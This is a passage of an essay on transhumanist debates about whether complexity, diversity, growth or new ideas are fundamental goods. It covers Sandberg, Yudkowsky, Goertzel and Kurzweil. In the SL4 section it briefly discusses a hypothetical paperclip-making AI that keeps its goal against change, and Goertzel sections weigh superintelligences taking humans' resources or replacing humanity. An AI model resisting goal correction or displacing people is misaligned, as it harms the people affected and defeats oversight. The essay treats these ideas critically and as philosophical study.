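Gomes Filho answered that life might need entropy to fall only to some local optimum, as on Earth. Sandberg replied that if low entropy were the aim, freezing "the entire world into a chunk of ice" would work much better. Complex structures need an entropy that is neither too low nor too high. They survive by exporting entropy to their surroundings, so the rate at which they can export it limits their complexity.

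His ice is as orderly and as dull as the million zeros, so opposing entropy can't by itself be a reason to value living things. Max More agreed that extropy was only a label. He also questioned the information-theoretic version of negentropy, because a signal informs only a mind that takes it in, and how much it conveys seems to depend on what that mind already knows.

Although extropy had been called a metaphor, people still used it as a standard. In November 1997 Sandberg proposed judging technologies by whether they amplify extropy. He rated the Internet highly and criticised television for sending identical programmes to a passive audience, though he granted that television also supplies experience and information. The definition he quoted still included the word "measure", but he did not measure anything, and most people on the list would have thought the same of television anyway.

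### The charge that extropianism had no foundation

Jean-François Virey's *Extropianism: A Philosophy Without a Foundation* (1999) attacked the 1998 definition of extropy from inside the movement. More had defined extropy by listing its ingredients, which Virey compared to defining "animal" as horses, cats and fish. That comparison is unfair, since a list of goods needn't have a common essence, and Frankena's list has none. But when the goods conflict, someone has to say how much each counts, and More never did. Virey found a conflict between order and the capacity for improvement. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had argued that evolution works best between order and chaos, so nobody can maximize both order and the capacity for improvement. Virey called this a contradiction, but it is a trade-off.

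His examples are a stronger objection. Sorting a library by colour increases its order, and filling a computer with junk from the Internet increases its information. Hitler, he suggests, increased the order of German politics.

More replied that sorting the books adds extropy only if the new order is "useful to you in ways that improve your life", and that junk wastes time and hides whatever is worth finding. This reply answers the examples but gives up the view that complexity is a fundamental good. If order counts only when it improves someone's life, its value is instrumental, and the fundamental good is whatever makes lives better. More had already written in the 1998 version of the *Principles* that Extropians did not pursue technological advance for its own sake. By *Principles of Extropy* (2003), he had removed information from the definition, changed "order" to "functional order",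 and described extropy as a metaphor for everything that "contributes to our flourishing".

Sandberg thought that Virey had conflated information with order. Chaotic systems are high in information, whereas order, in the sense of symmetry and regularity, means low algorithmic complexity. The *Principles* recommended a world of neither noise nor maximum regularity. He cited the physicist Christoph Adami's work on evolving populations, which found that information passes best from one generation to the next at an intermediate mutation rate, because too many mutations destroy what the genes record about the environment and too few slow evolution down. Sandberg admitted that extending this from genes to ideas was perhaps dangerous, and he still ended by asking, "how do we define extropy?"

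More considered deriving the *Principles* from a few basic ideas but feared that this would encourage dogma, and Yudkowsky told him to listen to those misgivings. Within days More had written a draft that defined extropy as a metaphor, and Yudkowsky quoted the draft on the list. Two years later Sandberg gave the most candid answer to Virey. He wrote that the *Principles* were never a complete system and that they inherit their values from humanism and liberalism, as one piece of software inherits features from another. So extropianism was founded on humanism and liberalism rather than on complexity.

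### Rainforests and diamond reefs

Sandberg had gone much further than More. On 2 February 1997, a newcomer called cyberedward wrote to the list about books that predicted an ecological catastrophe. Sandberg (1997) replied the next day, in *Re: Coming Ecological Catastrophe*, that "complex, diverse systems" were a fundamental good in his personal ethics. He called this "a completely arbitrary basis, but it works quite well". He concluded from it that a biosphere is very valuable, that keeping it diverse is an ethical act, and that he should try to persuade others of this. He thought most Extropians roughly agreed that extropic systems are valuable, and he called them "very radical environmentalists" because they wanted to extend the biosphere to the whole universe.

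Within hours, Finney (1997) saw a problem and asked whether, if diversity is good, people should introduce competitors into forests where one kind of tree dominates, or irrigate the desert. Environmentalists usually want to preserve even stark landscapes. Technology might also soon produce ecosystems far more complex than any evolution had produced, and maximizing diversity might then mean demolishing the rainforests to make room for them. Alexander Chislenko (1997) added that texts and programs already generated novelty faster than genes ever had. He saw little reason to keep large territories for sparse original life forms, since life had never left large areas of stone bare to preserve the pre-biological environment.

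Sandberg asked in return whether a jungle and a desert together are more diverse than two jungles. A sparse desert has its own life forms, which he thought differ more from jungle life than comparable jungle species differ from each other.

Whether Sandberg is right depends on how diversity is measured. Suppose two jungles have 1,000 species each and share 800 of them, and a desert has 100 species found nowhere else. The two jungles together hold 1,200 species, while one jungle and the desert hold 1,100, so a simple count favours irrigating the desert. Sandberg needs a measure that gives extra weight to things that are very different from each other. Conservation biologists have one that adds up the lengths of the branches connecting a set of species on the evolutionary tree. But desert beetles sit close to jungle beetles on that tree, so even this measure might favour the second jungle.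 Sandberg wrote that he was sure someone could put his idea more rigorously, but he did not develop it further.

He answered the threat to the rainforests in a similar way, arguing that a world with both rainforests and "digital diamond coral reefs" would be richer than a world covered with reefs alone. That is plausible, but it justifies protecting only as much rainforest as its species need to survive and keep interacting, and would let Finney's machines take the rest.

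Other subscribers defended nature as a means to other ends. Lee Daniel Crocker (1997) wanted to keep wild species because they are the best data for theories of evolution, including theories about his own mind. This reason no longer applies once scientists have learned what they need, and he said that a computer that woke up and argued with him might change his opinion. Finney raised a problem for people who value diversity, whether as an end or as a means. Each owner of a vacant lot gains more from paving it than she loses through the tiny effect on the planet's diversity, so a market can leave everyone with less diversity than they want.

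### Agreement with ordinary morality

On 4 February, Bostrom (1997) asked in *Anders Sandberg's Value System* what Sandberg meant by saying that his system worked quite well, and whether he was judging it by some other, non-arbitrary system of values.

Either answer to the question is a problem for Sandberg. If complexity is the standard, then saying that a complexity ethics works well is empty, because every ethics does well by its own standard. If the standard is something else, then Sandberg trusts that standard more than complexity, and it seems to be his real foundation. Later that year, Mitchell Porter (1997) made the point in general terms, arguing that one morality is better than another only according to some third morality.

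Sandberg replied to Bostrom that most ethical systems overlap, whatever divine or philosophical support they claim. Almost all recommend kindness, he said, and practically none permit killing or stealing. He attributed this to ideas and societies evolving together, since the systems in use are ones that tend to keep a society running. He was surprised that precepts such as not killing follow from his complexity ethics "without adding extra assumptions". This suggested to him that the theory was compatible with ordinary ethics, might work in a society, and was in some sense minimal.

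Many philosophers would accept this form of argument. Scientists test a theory against observations, and John Rawls proposed testing an ethical theory against considered judgements, adjusting each to the other until they agree. If a theory's premise doesn't mention killing but implies that killing is wrong, the theory has passed a test it might have failed.

This was an easy test, though, because hedonists, Kantians and Christians can also explain why killing is usually wrong, so Sandberg's success gives no reason to prefer his explanation to theirs. People are among the most complex things known, so a rule against destroying complex things will usually forbid killing people, whether or not their complexity is what makes killing them wrong. Evidence for the complexity view would have to come from cases where it disagrees with its rivals, such as the two equally harmful diseases, and there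 ordinary judgement seems to go against it.

Sandberg's derivation also gives the wrong prohibition on killing. If killing is wrong because it destroys a complex system, then it is permissible when a more complex system takes the victim's place, which ordinary morality denies. Sandberg also mentioned stealing, but stealing a painting doesn't make it less complex. Five years later he tried to derive the wrongness of theft from the *Extropian Principles* instead. He argued that theft is a kind of coercion, and that coercion undermines self-direction by weakening the connection between what people choose and what happens to them. He then asked, "But why is self-direction in the principles?" and concluded that this reasoning yields only a weak ethical statement.

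Common morality has also been badly wrong. For centuries it permitted slavery in much of the world, so an ethics that agreed with it perfectly would have been wrong too. In *Future-proof ethics*, Holden Karnofsky looks for principles that will seem right after much more moral progress, even where they conflict with conventional wisdom today. Past errors are a reason to treat agreement with common morality as weak evidence, but it is still some evidence, because reformers also had to start from judgements that people already held, such as the wrongness of cruelty.

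### The boredom explanation

Bostrom's message, which ended with a smiley, also relayed a theory about Sandberg from David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. Pearce supposed that Sandberg almost never suffered because his dopamine pathways were hyperactive. In his account, the closest Sandberg came to suffering was occasional boredom, so boredom became his idea of evil. Since repetition and monotony cause boredom, he came to see their opposite, complexity, as the supreme good.

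"Touché!" Sandberg replied. He liked the explanation, which fitted "almost too well". He said that he did consider boredom one of the greatest evils in the universe, and that it was one of the reasons he had become a transhumanist. He added that he might soon get the chance to examine his own nervous system and would look at the dopamine pathways.

Sandberg had accepted an explanation of why he believed complexity was good, but this did not commit him to thinking the belief was false. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of where it came from. The origin of a belief can still matter, however. Someone who learns that her thermometer is stuck at twenty degrees no longer has a reason to think the room is at twenty degrees, although it may well be. Similarly, if Sandberg's brain chemistry would have made complexity seem good to him whether or not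 it was, then his impression is not evidence either way. Unless boredom also explains other people's convictions, this argument does not affect them.

The explanation was a guess, unsupported by any measurement, and similar guesses could be made about anyone. A person who has been in great pain may come to think that suffering is the supreme evil, and a critic could explain Pearce's ethics in a similar way. Sandberg had offered the same kind of explanation the day before. When Chislenko remarked that complex information structures are less fun to lie under than palm trees, Sandberg answered that people find palm trees pleasant because they evolved alongside them, and that a being from a nanotechnological ecology might be just as content in a beam of reflected sunlight.

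Sandberg's reply to Bostrom has the same problem more broadly. If ethical systems resemble each other because societies that adopted them held together, then people would have condemned killing whether or not killing is wrong. Sandberg had offered his agreement with common morality as support, but this explanation undermines common morality as evidence, just as Pearce's theory undermines Sandberg's taste for complexity. He could consistently say that a society living by his ethics would function, but he would need a different argument to show that complexity is good.

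Pearce's theory most damages the case for complexity as a fundamental good by suggesting that the value at stake is avoiding boredom. Boredom is bad for the person who is bored. If Sandberg was objecting to boredom, then complexity is valuable only as a remedy for it, and his objection doesn't apply to a monotonous biosphere that nobody visits.

The next day Porter wondered whether an immortal who had a theory of everything and a perfect ethics would be doomed to boredom. Sandberg thought not, because someone who knows the basic rules still doesn't know everything that follows from them. Players of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a few simple rules, kept finding patterns that surprised them. Sandberg added that people could also create new worlds, and he asked what the simplest universe would be that could produce systems as complex as those in this one, a question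 close to Leibniz's about God. Forste had gone further in 1996 with a tongue-in-cheek "Law of Extropy". He reasoned that efforts to understand the universe add to its complexity, so the complexity always grows faster than anyone's understanding of it, and he need never worry about getting bored.

But in the same post Sandberg described boredom as a defence against getting stuck in a loop, and imagined adjusting the "boredom threshold" of the parts of his future mind. One part could then happily catalogue every star in the galaxy, and monotony would not be bad for it. If the whole point of complexity were to avoid boredom, turning boredom off would be much easier than filling the universe with rainforests and reefs. Sandberg has never been content with that solution, so either avoiding boredom isn't his only reason for valuing complexity, or his values began there but no longer depend on it.

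### Yudkowsky's new ideas

On 4 February Yudkowsky, then seventeen, wrote that Sandberg's view reminded him of an ethical system he had once tried: "The basic good is new ideas." Yudkowsky (1997), in *Ethical Groundings*, admitted that he had come to it by mistake. While trying to work out where mental energy comes from, he had guessed that new ideas create it by starting new currents of thought. In retrospect he thought this guess completely wrong, but the more he considered new ideas as a goal, the more they seemed a serious candidate for the meaning of life.

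He argued that the meaning of life, whatever it is, can presumably be viewed at some level as a complex system or a piece of information. A second copy of the same information is probably worth no more than a single copy, so only something new should add value. He also strongly suspected that the meaning of life needs consciousness, "or some similar ontologically engineered substance", in which to exist. He concluded that the likeliest way to maximize it was to increase the number of new ideas that conscious beings hold.

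Yudkowsky therefore disagreed with Sandberg about the value of nature. He considered an entire ecology essentially valueless because it is far less complex than one human brain and is not conscious. He would "happily destroy a biosphere" to save a human life, as long as the biosphere supported no sentient beings.

His system encouraged individualism, critical thinking, science, science fiction, new frontiers and, above all, ways of enhancing intelligence. He found this very Extropian, although he had invented it before he heard of the movement. By then he had read *Great Mambo Chicken*, Ed Regis's book about transhumanist schemes, and he had grown up a libertarian. He proposed defining extropy as "new ideas". By 1997 he had abandoned this view and made the Singularity his goal instead of new ideas, arguing that anyone who wants to maximize the meaning of life should first find out what it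 is.

The argument depends on describing the meaning of life as information. But one can describe anything as information or a complex system, including a toothache or a death camp, so describing good things this way doesn't show that information is what makes them good.

His ranking of brain above biosphere is also less obvious than he made it sound. The genomes of the world's plants alone, about 400,000 species, hold more than $10^{15}$ bits, at a few billion letters of DNA per species and two bits per letter. A human brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, which at a few bits each gives somewhat less. Much of the DNA is repetitive or common to many species, so compression might reverse the order, but the answer then depends on the choice of measure. Requiring consciousness gives his ranking without any counting, but it means that complexity matters only inside conscious minds. A lifeless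 cave, a forest without animals and Moore's unseen world would then have no intrinsic value, as on the view Moore adopted when he changed his mind in 1912.

New ideas are a strange thing to maximize. A new method of torture would count as a new idea, and a miserable prisoner who thought of something original every hour would be doing better than a contented gardener who didn't. Yudkowsky did not discuss such cases in his post. Tony Csoka (1997) replied that night, objecting to the whole search for a meaning of life, which he compared to asking for the meaning of a shoelace. He thought people had a duty to create the noblest purpose they could.

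Yudkowsky's later formulation is more careful. In a September 2002 message that Sandberg quoted, he suggested "increasing the nonduplicated complexity of the universe" as a likely moral principle, meaning that running one happy conscious process twice is less desirable than running two different happy processes. Because both processes are happy, novelty no longer has to supply all the value. He denied that the principle gives any reason to care about variety in race, body type or dress, but Sandberg disagreed, because bodies affect how people think. Novelty is also only one value among several in the thesis about the complexity of human values that Yudkowsky went on to popularize. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* describes a future with every human value except novelty, in which individuals replay one optimal experience forever.

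### Sandberg's later defences of diversity

Sandberg kept his view. In May 2001 a subscriber named Robert Bradbury put what he called the "Extropians Dilemma" to the list. If a superintelligence could use matter and energy far more efficiently than people do to develop complexity, how could an Extropian justify holding on to her own share? Sandberg (2001) answered that the aim was never to combat entropy, since turning off all the stars and freezing the universe would do that just as well and be "exceedingly boring". The aim was to increase value, and value has no single scale. One cannot say that a superintelligence equals a billion humans. One can say only that a superintelligence $S$ and a human $H$ together are worth more than either alone:

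$$V(S + H) > V(S), \qquad V(S + H) > V(H).$$

This ordering doesn't establish whether $S$ is worth more than $H$. It also doesn't answer Bradbury, who was asking about scarce resources. If the matter in a human body could be used to build a second, different superintelligence $S'$, the choice is between $S + H$ and $S + S'$, and neither contains the other. Sandberg seems to have seen this, because he turned to rights. He argued that when people disagree about what is valuable, the best policy is to give every agent as much freedom as possible, including the right to continue existing. That is a good liberal argument, but it doesn't depend on complexity having value.

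Sandberg gave a fuller picture in *A vision* (July 2003). He imagined eagles over the canyons of Mars, evolving machines on Mercury and a wave of living things spreading from galaxy to galaxy, and proposed to "turn the universe into a garden". He wrote that life has inherent worth that rock and plasma lack, because it can grow, change and become aware. He added that each blade of grass or bacterium has a history that will never occur again, which makes it "a kind of one-of-a-kind snowflake". But snowflakes and pebbles have unrepeatable histories too, so if uniqueness alone made things valuable, rock and plasma would also have plenty of value. Life's potential for growth and awareness distinguishes grass from snowflakes much better, but it makes grass valuable for what it might lead to.

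In a 2020 interview with Lydia Laurenson, *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, he compared the best future to a coral reef. He hoped for an explosion of different posthuman species, some as big as whales and others as small as worms. Besides disasters, he feared states that would trap humanity in something "eternally homogenous, painful, or bad". He acknowledged that a reef also has moray eels and nasty things that come up at night, and he did not think that people could remove all the suffering from such a future, but he said, "I just think it's worth it." The creatures that suffered might disagree, and he did not say how much suffering the variety would justify.

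Sandberg stated the view most precisely in April 2023, on the podcast *Hear This Idea*. He said that diversity is good, and not merely useful, "even if nothing in that ecosystem is even conscious" and nobody ever sees it. Boredom cannot explain this view, which commits him to protecting the unseen cave if it is complex enough. As an example of monotony, he described a trillion identical Cotswold villages, all having tea and watching cricket, and he thought their value would level off. But he admitted that it is hard to build a theory in which diversity is valuable for its own sake, because "we don't have a good measure of diversity" or a good theory of complexity. In 1997 he had conceded that "diversity" was still somewhat arbitrary.

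He then offered a different defence. The universe began as hot plasma and later produced rocks and planets, then life, then consciousness, then intelligence, and each step may have brought a new kind of value into existence. Nobody has reason to think the list is complete, so it makes sense to keep many complex systems going in case they produce another kind of value. This may be his best argument, and someone who sees no value in complexity itself can accept it, because it treats diversity as a means to goods not yet discovered. But it draws on a single history, which also produced new kinds of harm. Nothing could suffer before there were conscious animals, and whatever comes after consciousness may have its own equivalent of pain.

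## Goertzel, Kurzweil and the value of growing patterns, 2000–2010

Sandberg was willing to accept some suffering for the sake of variety, but he never said how much. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Ben Goertzel (2004) valued both happiness and the growth of patterns in their own right, so a future could fail by being either miserable or dull. Goertzel, an American AI researcher, was then designing Novamente, a system he hoped would lead to machines with general intelligence.

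Goertzel borrowed the word "Transcension" from a novel by Damien Broderick and used it for any technological change that transforms the nature of life and mind. The Singularity would be a sudden Transcension. Because he expected later minds to be very unlike human ones, he wanted principles abstract enough to apply to them. He thought reason could show which rules serve a principle, but that the choice of the principle must ultimately rest on something nonrational. In a 2002 essay, he had defined a "positive" force in the universe as one "in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system".

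### From joy to growth to choice

Goertzel began with what he called Cosmic Hedonism, the view that the only aim is the greatest total happiness in the universe. He worried that the best universe might then be a single unending wave of pleasure, with no thought, no people and nothing going on. He called this the "universal orgasm" and wanted a theory that ruled it out. A convinced hedonist could reply that if such a universe contains the most happiness, it is the best one, and that people recoil only because they imagine it would be boring.

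Goertzel also valued growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This is a complexity view because it counts growth as good in addition to any happiness it brings. An unchanging state of ecstasy does badly by this standard because it adds no patterns after its first moment.

Happiness and growth need not be connected, though. One galaxy could hold the wave of bliss while the next held a machine that grew ever more intricate crystals for nobody to look at. Happiness would be as high as possible and patterns would keep multiplying, but the result would be hardly less bleak than the bliss alone. Goertzel partly noticed this, since he wrote that growth excludes the universal orgasm "unless" the amount of pattern keeps increasing. The universal orgasm probably seems lacking to people because it has no friendship, no discovery and no one to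 enjoy them, and growth as he defined it guarantees none of these.

In *What Is Cosmism?*, Goertzel (2010) described a pattern as a representation of something as something simpler. By this definition, a million coin tosses contain almost no pattern, because nothing much shorter represents them, so he avoids ranking noise above everything else. But he added that the perceiving mind decides what counts as simpler. Two minds with different ideas of simplicity could therefore disagree about whether the patterns in the same universe were growing.

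Valuing joy and growth together gives no reason to prefer human beings. People are far from being as happy as possible, and Goertzel wrote that they are "basically begging to be transcended". The matter they are made of could be used for something happier and more intricate. He acknowledged that the two values would allow someone to painlessly annihilate unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones.

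He responded by adding choice, which gave the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice". He thought sentient beings should be free to choose their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. He considered adding compassion, but decided that it would follow from the rest, because beings who want joy and growth, and who respect each other's choices, will usually find that kindness induces others to contribute. This argument gives them little reason to be kind to those who have nothing to contribute.

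### Three futures

Nobody can always maximize several quantities at once, so the values need weights. Goertzel saw that different weights would lead to different outcomes, but he didn't propose any. Some invented scores out of ten show how much the outcome depends on the weights.

| Future | Joy | Growth | Choice | Joy alone | Average of joy and growth | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
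| Static bliss | 10 | 0 | 0 | **10** | 5 | 3.3 |
| Replacement of humans by happier, more complex minds | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | **9.5** | 6.7 |
| Coexistence of humans and new minds | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | **7** |

Each step of Goertzel's argument changes the winner. Joy alone favours static bliss, joy and growth favour replacement, and all three together favour coexistence.

Coexistence wins only narrowly. If choice has weight $w$ and joy and growth share the rest equally, replacement scores $9.5 - 8.5w$ and coexistence scores $6 + 3w$. Coexistence scores higher only if $w$ is more than about 0.30, so someone who gave choice a quarter of the weight would favor replacing humanity.

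The limit of ten also makes the theory look safer than it is. There is presumably a limit to how free people can be, and perhaps to how happy, but the amount of pattern in a growing universe has no obvious maximum. When a theory adds an unlimited quantity to limited ones, the unlimited quantity will eventually determine the result. Here, replacement ties with coexistence if its growth score rises from 10 to 11, and wins at 12.

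Goertzel's rule for conflicts weakens the protection further. When two beings want incompatible things, he sides with the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth in the universe. Suppose a family wants to keep its farm and a superintelligence wants to use the same atoms for something else. If the superintelligence would produce more joy and growth with them than the family does, it gets the farm. Elsewhere in the essay, Goertzel wrote that human choices would still be "respected and figured into the equation" in such cases, but the family could lose the farm anyway.

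Goertzel considered a version of his principle that puts choice first and uses joy and growth only to settle conflicts. He objected that everyone could then choose to play video games alone in simulated worlds forever, unhappy and learning nothing, without violating the principle. Many people would find that future sad too. But he considered it a flaw in a theory if it let free people refuse to grow, so he did not value growth only because people want it.

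### Why Goertzel did not value preservation

Philip Sutton, who read an early version of the essay, pointed out that it left out the preservation of what already exists. Goertzel, who named this value "Nostalgia", replied that he had omitted it because it mattered little to him. He was attached to his family and friends, to piñon pines and to his Jimi Hendrix CDs, and he thought he should be free to keep them if they made him happy. But he saw intrinsic value in growth and none in maintaining the past.

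Goertzel thought that growing new patterns and preserving old ones would conflict only in a "full" universe, in which every bit of matter and energy already belonged to a pattern that some sentient being cared about. In that case, he would choose growth over preservation. He doubted that a full universe would ever exist, so he hoped to keep the most important patterns and build new ones elsewhere.

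A conflict can arise much sooner than that, because nearby matter is easier to use than distant matter. An expanding civilization could find it convenient to take the Earth apart while most of the galaxy was still empty. But sparing the Earth would sacrifice little, since the planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A builder who put even a small value on human choices could easily give that up, but one who valued growth alone would have no reason to.

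Later in 2004, Goertzel came close to this conclusion in *The Foundations of Compassion in Pattern Dynamics*. He argued that if the universe can hold only a finite number of patterns, old ones have to die so that new and better ones can form, and that maximal compassion would stop growth. He saw little hope that an extremely powerful AI would care "more than a little bit" about preserving human beings in particular. He concluded that people's best chance was to make sure the AI had a very big universe, so that a little care would be enough to preserve them.

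Goertzel's definition also leaves open how to count growth when old patterns die. A forester who fells a mature wood every fifty years and replants it creates a great many patterns over the centuries, but ends with no more woodland than she started with. If only additions count, she has done enormous good by repeatedly destroying the wood. Subtracting the losses seems much more sensible, and on that count she has done no good overall. But this makes existing patterns worth as much as equally complex new ones, which gives Goertzel a reason to preserve them, though he said he had none. It still allows replacement whenever the new pattern is more complex than the old.

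### The debate on SL4

Much of the essay grew out of discussions on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started for people who took ideas such as the Singularity seriously. On 31 January, Goertzel (2004) asked the list in *Ethical theories* how to judge whole ethical systems rather than single acts. He followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged science by long-running research programmes rather than isolated hypotheses. For Lakatos, a good programme makes surprising predictions that come true. Goertzel suggested that a good ethical system goes together with good science, would win support in free discussion, and helps its followers grow psychologically.

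Two days later, in *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, Goertzel (2004) combined two subscribers' proposals into the Principle of Joyous Growth. Jef Albright had proposed growth as the basic principle, meaning the expansion of complexity and the emergence of new patterns from old ones. The other subscriber, known as Curzio, had proposed an abundance of pleasant experience. Goertzel suggested free choice and diversity as optional extras, and thought the principle had "no obvious stupidities". At this stage he also thought it was basically compatible with Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", a plan for machines that act for the benefit of humans. But when he finished his essay on 17 February, he described joy and growth without choice as "definitely not Friendly".

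Albright suggested taking the standard from the universe, by favouring ethical systems that embody what the universe already does. Rafal Smigrodzki (2004), in *RE: Ethical theories*, developed this into the rule "Formulate rules which will be accepted". He argued that "predictive ethics" predicts what people will come to regard as right, just as science predicts what will happen. In his view, an ethical system is better if its rules are widely and stably accepted. The universe tests these systems, because some individuals and societies survive in it and others do not.

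Smigrodzki admitted that this might sound like fatalism or "a strange tautology". A worse problem is that, by his standard, a conquering sect would be right and its victims wrong if the sect killed everyone who lived by other rules and brought up the next generation to revere its own. Its rules would then be widely and stably accepted. Smigrodzki himself mentioned the physical disappearance of a system's followers as one way in which a system can fail.

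Goertzel read the rule more generously. He reasoned that only minds that can choose can accept a rule, and that they will choose what makes them happy. They may choose badly out of ignorance, so they also need to become wiser. This again yields choice, joy and growth, although the growth is now inside minds rather than in the universe at large. Smigrodzki responded with an even more abstract version, which required only that rules achieve their own goals. Goertzel pointed out that a murderous programme can satisfy this version if the killer is consistent and effective. He took this to show how much the earlier version had depended on the word "accepted". But requiring acceptance excludes the murderer only if the victims' acceptance counts, and Smigrodzki's own account does not count the dead.

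Yudkowsky proposed starting instead from what he called humaneness, the character that people wish they had, which includes compassion, curiosity, a sense of humour and the wish to be a better person. He wanted to preserve this rather than all of human nature, which includes tribalism as well as empathy. Yudkowsky complained that an early draft of Goertzel's essay misrepresented him, so Goertzel devised a similar position, named it Humane AI, and criticised that instead.

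Goertzel objected that people's wishes differ, and that different ways of combining them may give different results. He also objected that most people's wishes may be mistaken. Most of humanity, for instance, thinks it good to believe in God, but Goertzel thought this belief had done great harm and should not be passed on to machines. He also noted that most people once accepted slavery. One could instead ask what people would wish if they were wiser, but he thought this required an outside standard of wisdom.

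The second objection also applies to Goertzel. He asked who he was to judge "the vast mass of humanity", and his only answer was that humanity had been wrong before. That is a reason to doubt common opinion, but it doesn't show that growth is a better guide. A defender of humaneness could also cite Goertzel as an example of a human being who thought hard about his values and came to care about more than human beings. If growth really matters, other people who reflect may come to agree with him, and a process that starts from human wishes can reach the same conclusion. If they would not agree even after long reflection, he has some reason to wonder whether growth is just his personal taste.

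### Values as "universal attractors"

Goertzel thought his values had a better basis than taste. An attractor is a state or pattern that a system tends to settle into from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Goertzel used "universal attractor" to mean a pattern that appears in many kinds of complex system. He believed that growth, joy, choice and a moderate amount of compassion were such patterns. He inferred that they would survive in a machine that kept rewriting itself, but that "Don't kill humans" was too specific to last and humaneness too messy. He also held that, all else being equal, ethical principles are better if they harmonize with "the intrinsic nature of the universe".

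The inference about machines is an empirical prediction, and Goertzel wanted to test it on simple self-modifying programs. Members of the SL4 list had already discussed a case that counts against it. Keith Henson suggested that a machine built to make paperclips might start thinking about what paperclips are for and switch to making report covers. Yudkowsky replied on 15 February, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" A mind that wants only paperclips will judge any proposed change to itself by how many paperclips would result, so it has a reason to keep its goal, however specific. The goal might still drift if the machine made mistakes in rewriting itself. An abstract goal might survive such mistakes better, but Goertzel did not explain why it should.

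He conceded that a lust for power would probably survive repeated rewriting because it is simple and abstract, though he expected few machines to end up with it unless someone built it in. But if a lust for power is as durable as joy, a value's durability is not evidence that it is good.

Many unpleasant things are also attractors in Goertzel's sense. Parasitism has evolved independently more than two hundred times among animals. An isolated physical system approaches thermal equilibrium, in which nothing interesting happens, from almost any starting point. If harmony with the universe makes a principle better, parasitism and equilibrium seem to qualify at least as well as joy does.

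Goertzel's arguments for joy and choice are also selective. He saw a movement towards joy in evolution because humans seem capable of more of it than trilobites, but evolution also increased the capacity to suffer. As evidence for choice, he noted that strong-willed creatures survive and produce more creatures with wills of their own. But wolves have wills and do not respect those of sheep. The survival of strong-willed creatures explains why beings make choices but gives no reason to honour the choices of others.

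In October, Michael Wilson (2004) raised a more basic objection on the list in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*. He argued that physics determines how probable different events are, and that this is the only preference it contains. Expecting it also to contain desires for goal-seeking agents is "simply a layer confusion", unless someone designed the universe. Goertzel conceded much of this in his essay on compassion the same month. He argued that compassion is natural because patterns tend to persist, so the patterns in one mind favour similar patterns in another, and that this was why people care most about those who resemble them. But he acknowledged that this only describes the ethics that exists, and that one has to add a value system to conclude that anyone ought to be compassionate. For his own, he again used freedom, growth and joy.

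Goertzel never quite gave up the idea. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he said some goals seemed stupid to him because they were "out of harmony with the Cosmos", though he called this an intuitive feeling.

Taking harmony with the universe seriously might require people to give way. Goertzel argued that in nature the old gives way to the new when its time has come, and that Yudkowsky's plan contradicted this. Drawing on Nietzsche's idea of a good death, he imagined a species that recognizes it has made itself obsolete and ends itself gracefully, which he called the "Tao of Speciecide". He said he was being "intentionally outrageous" and would never act against his own species, but he also wrote that he didn't know whether it was best, in general, for humanity to survive. Voluntary Joyous Growth permits such an ending only if the species consents. Because a species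 can't consent as a whole, its members would each have to, and some would surely refuse.

In practice Goertzel was more cautious. He recommended research on AI systems less intelligent than humans, followed by public discussion. He would then go ahead unless the dangers looked too great, in which case he would build a stable AI guardian to hold back further development. He rejected lying to the public about the risks or acting against most people's will, because both conflicted with his value of choice.

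### Kurzweil's order and Gould's drunkard

Albright's argument depends on the assumption that the universe tends towards growth. The best-known case for such a tendency appeared the following year in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where Ray Kurzweil described evolution as a process that creates patterns of increasing order. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs. In the first four, the patterns are carried in turn by different things: atoms and molecules, DNA, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology, and in the sixth, this merged intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the universe, which "wakes up". Kurzweil thought the purpose of the universe, like that of human lives, was to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge.

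Kurzweil distinguished order from information. By his estimate, the positions and states of the atoms in a kilogram of rock hold about $10^{27}$ bits, roughly a hundred million billion times as many as the human genome, but nearly all of that information is random and useless. He defined order as "information that fits a purpose", and the better the fit, the greater the order. More order often requires more complexity, but not always. Replacing several clumsy theories with one elegant theory, for example, increases order while reducing complexity.

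Strictly speaking, Kurzweil valued complexity only where it serves a purpose, so any problem with the purpose is also a problem for his account. In biology he took the purpose to be survival. By this standard, the tapeworm's ancestors became more orderly when they lost their gut, and the plague bacterium is highly ordered. Kurzweil could say that only some purposes count, such as knowledge and love, but then those are the goods, and order is a means to them.

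Some of Kurzweil's readers wanted a more radical future. Goertzel complained that Kurzweil sometimes made life after the Singularity sound much like the present "but with funkier technology around".

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had already disputed the biological part of this story. In *Full House* (1996), he accepted that the most complex organisms today are more complex than any alive three billion years ago, but denied that evolution has a drive towards complexity. He compared it to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and a gutter. The drunkard is as likely to lurch one way as the other, but he cannot go through the wall, so if he staggers for long enough he will end up in the gutter. Life likewise began near a lower limit of complexity, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live independently. Lineages that changed at random could therefore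 spread only towards greater complexity.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a lineage goes through $n$ changes, each equally likely to raise or lower its complexity by one unit, and that it cannot fall below the minimum. Its average distance above the minimum is then

$$\sqrt{2n/\pi} \approx 0.8\sqrt{n},$$

which is 8 units after 100 changes and 80 units after 10,000. The average keeps rising without any drive. The most common position remains close to the wall, which fits the fact that most organisms are still microbes.

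A drive towards complexity would also make lineages that were already far from the wall gain complexity more often than they lost it. Gould cited the biologist Daniel McShea, who compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no such bias. Robert Wright replied to Gould in *Nonzero* (1999) that arms races, such as those between predators and their prey, can push both sides towards greater complexity. Both could be right, since a push in a few lineages might hardly show in an average over all of them.

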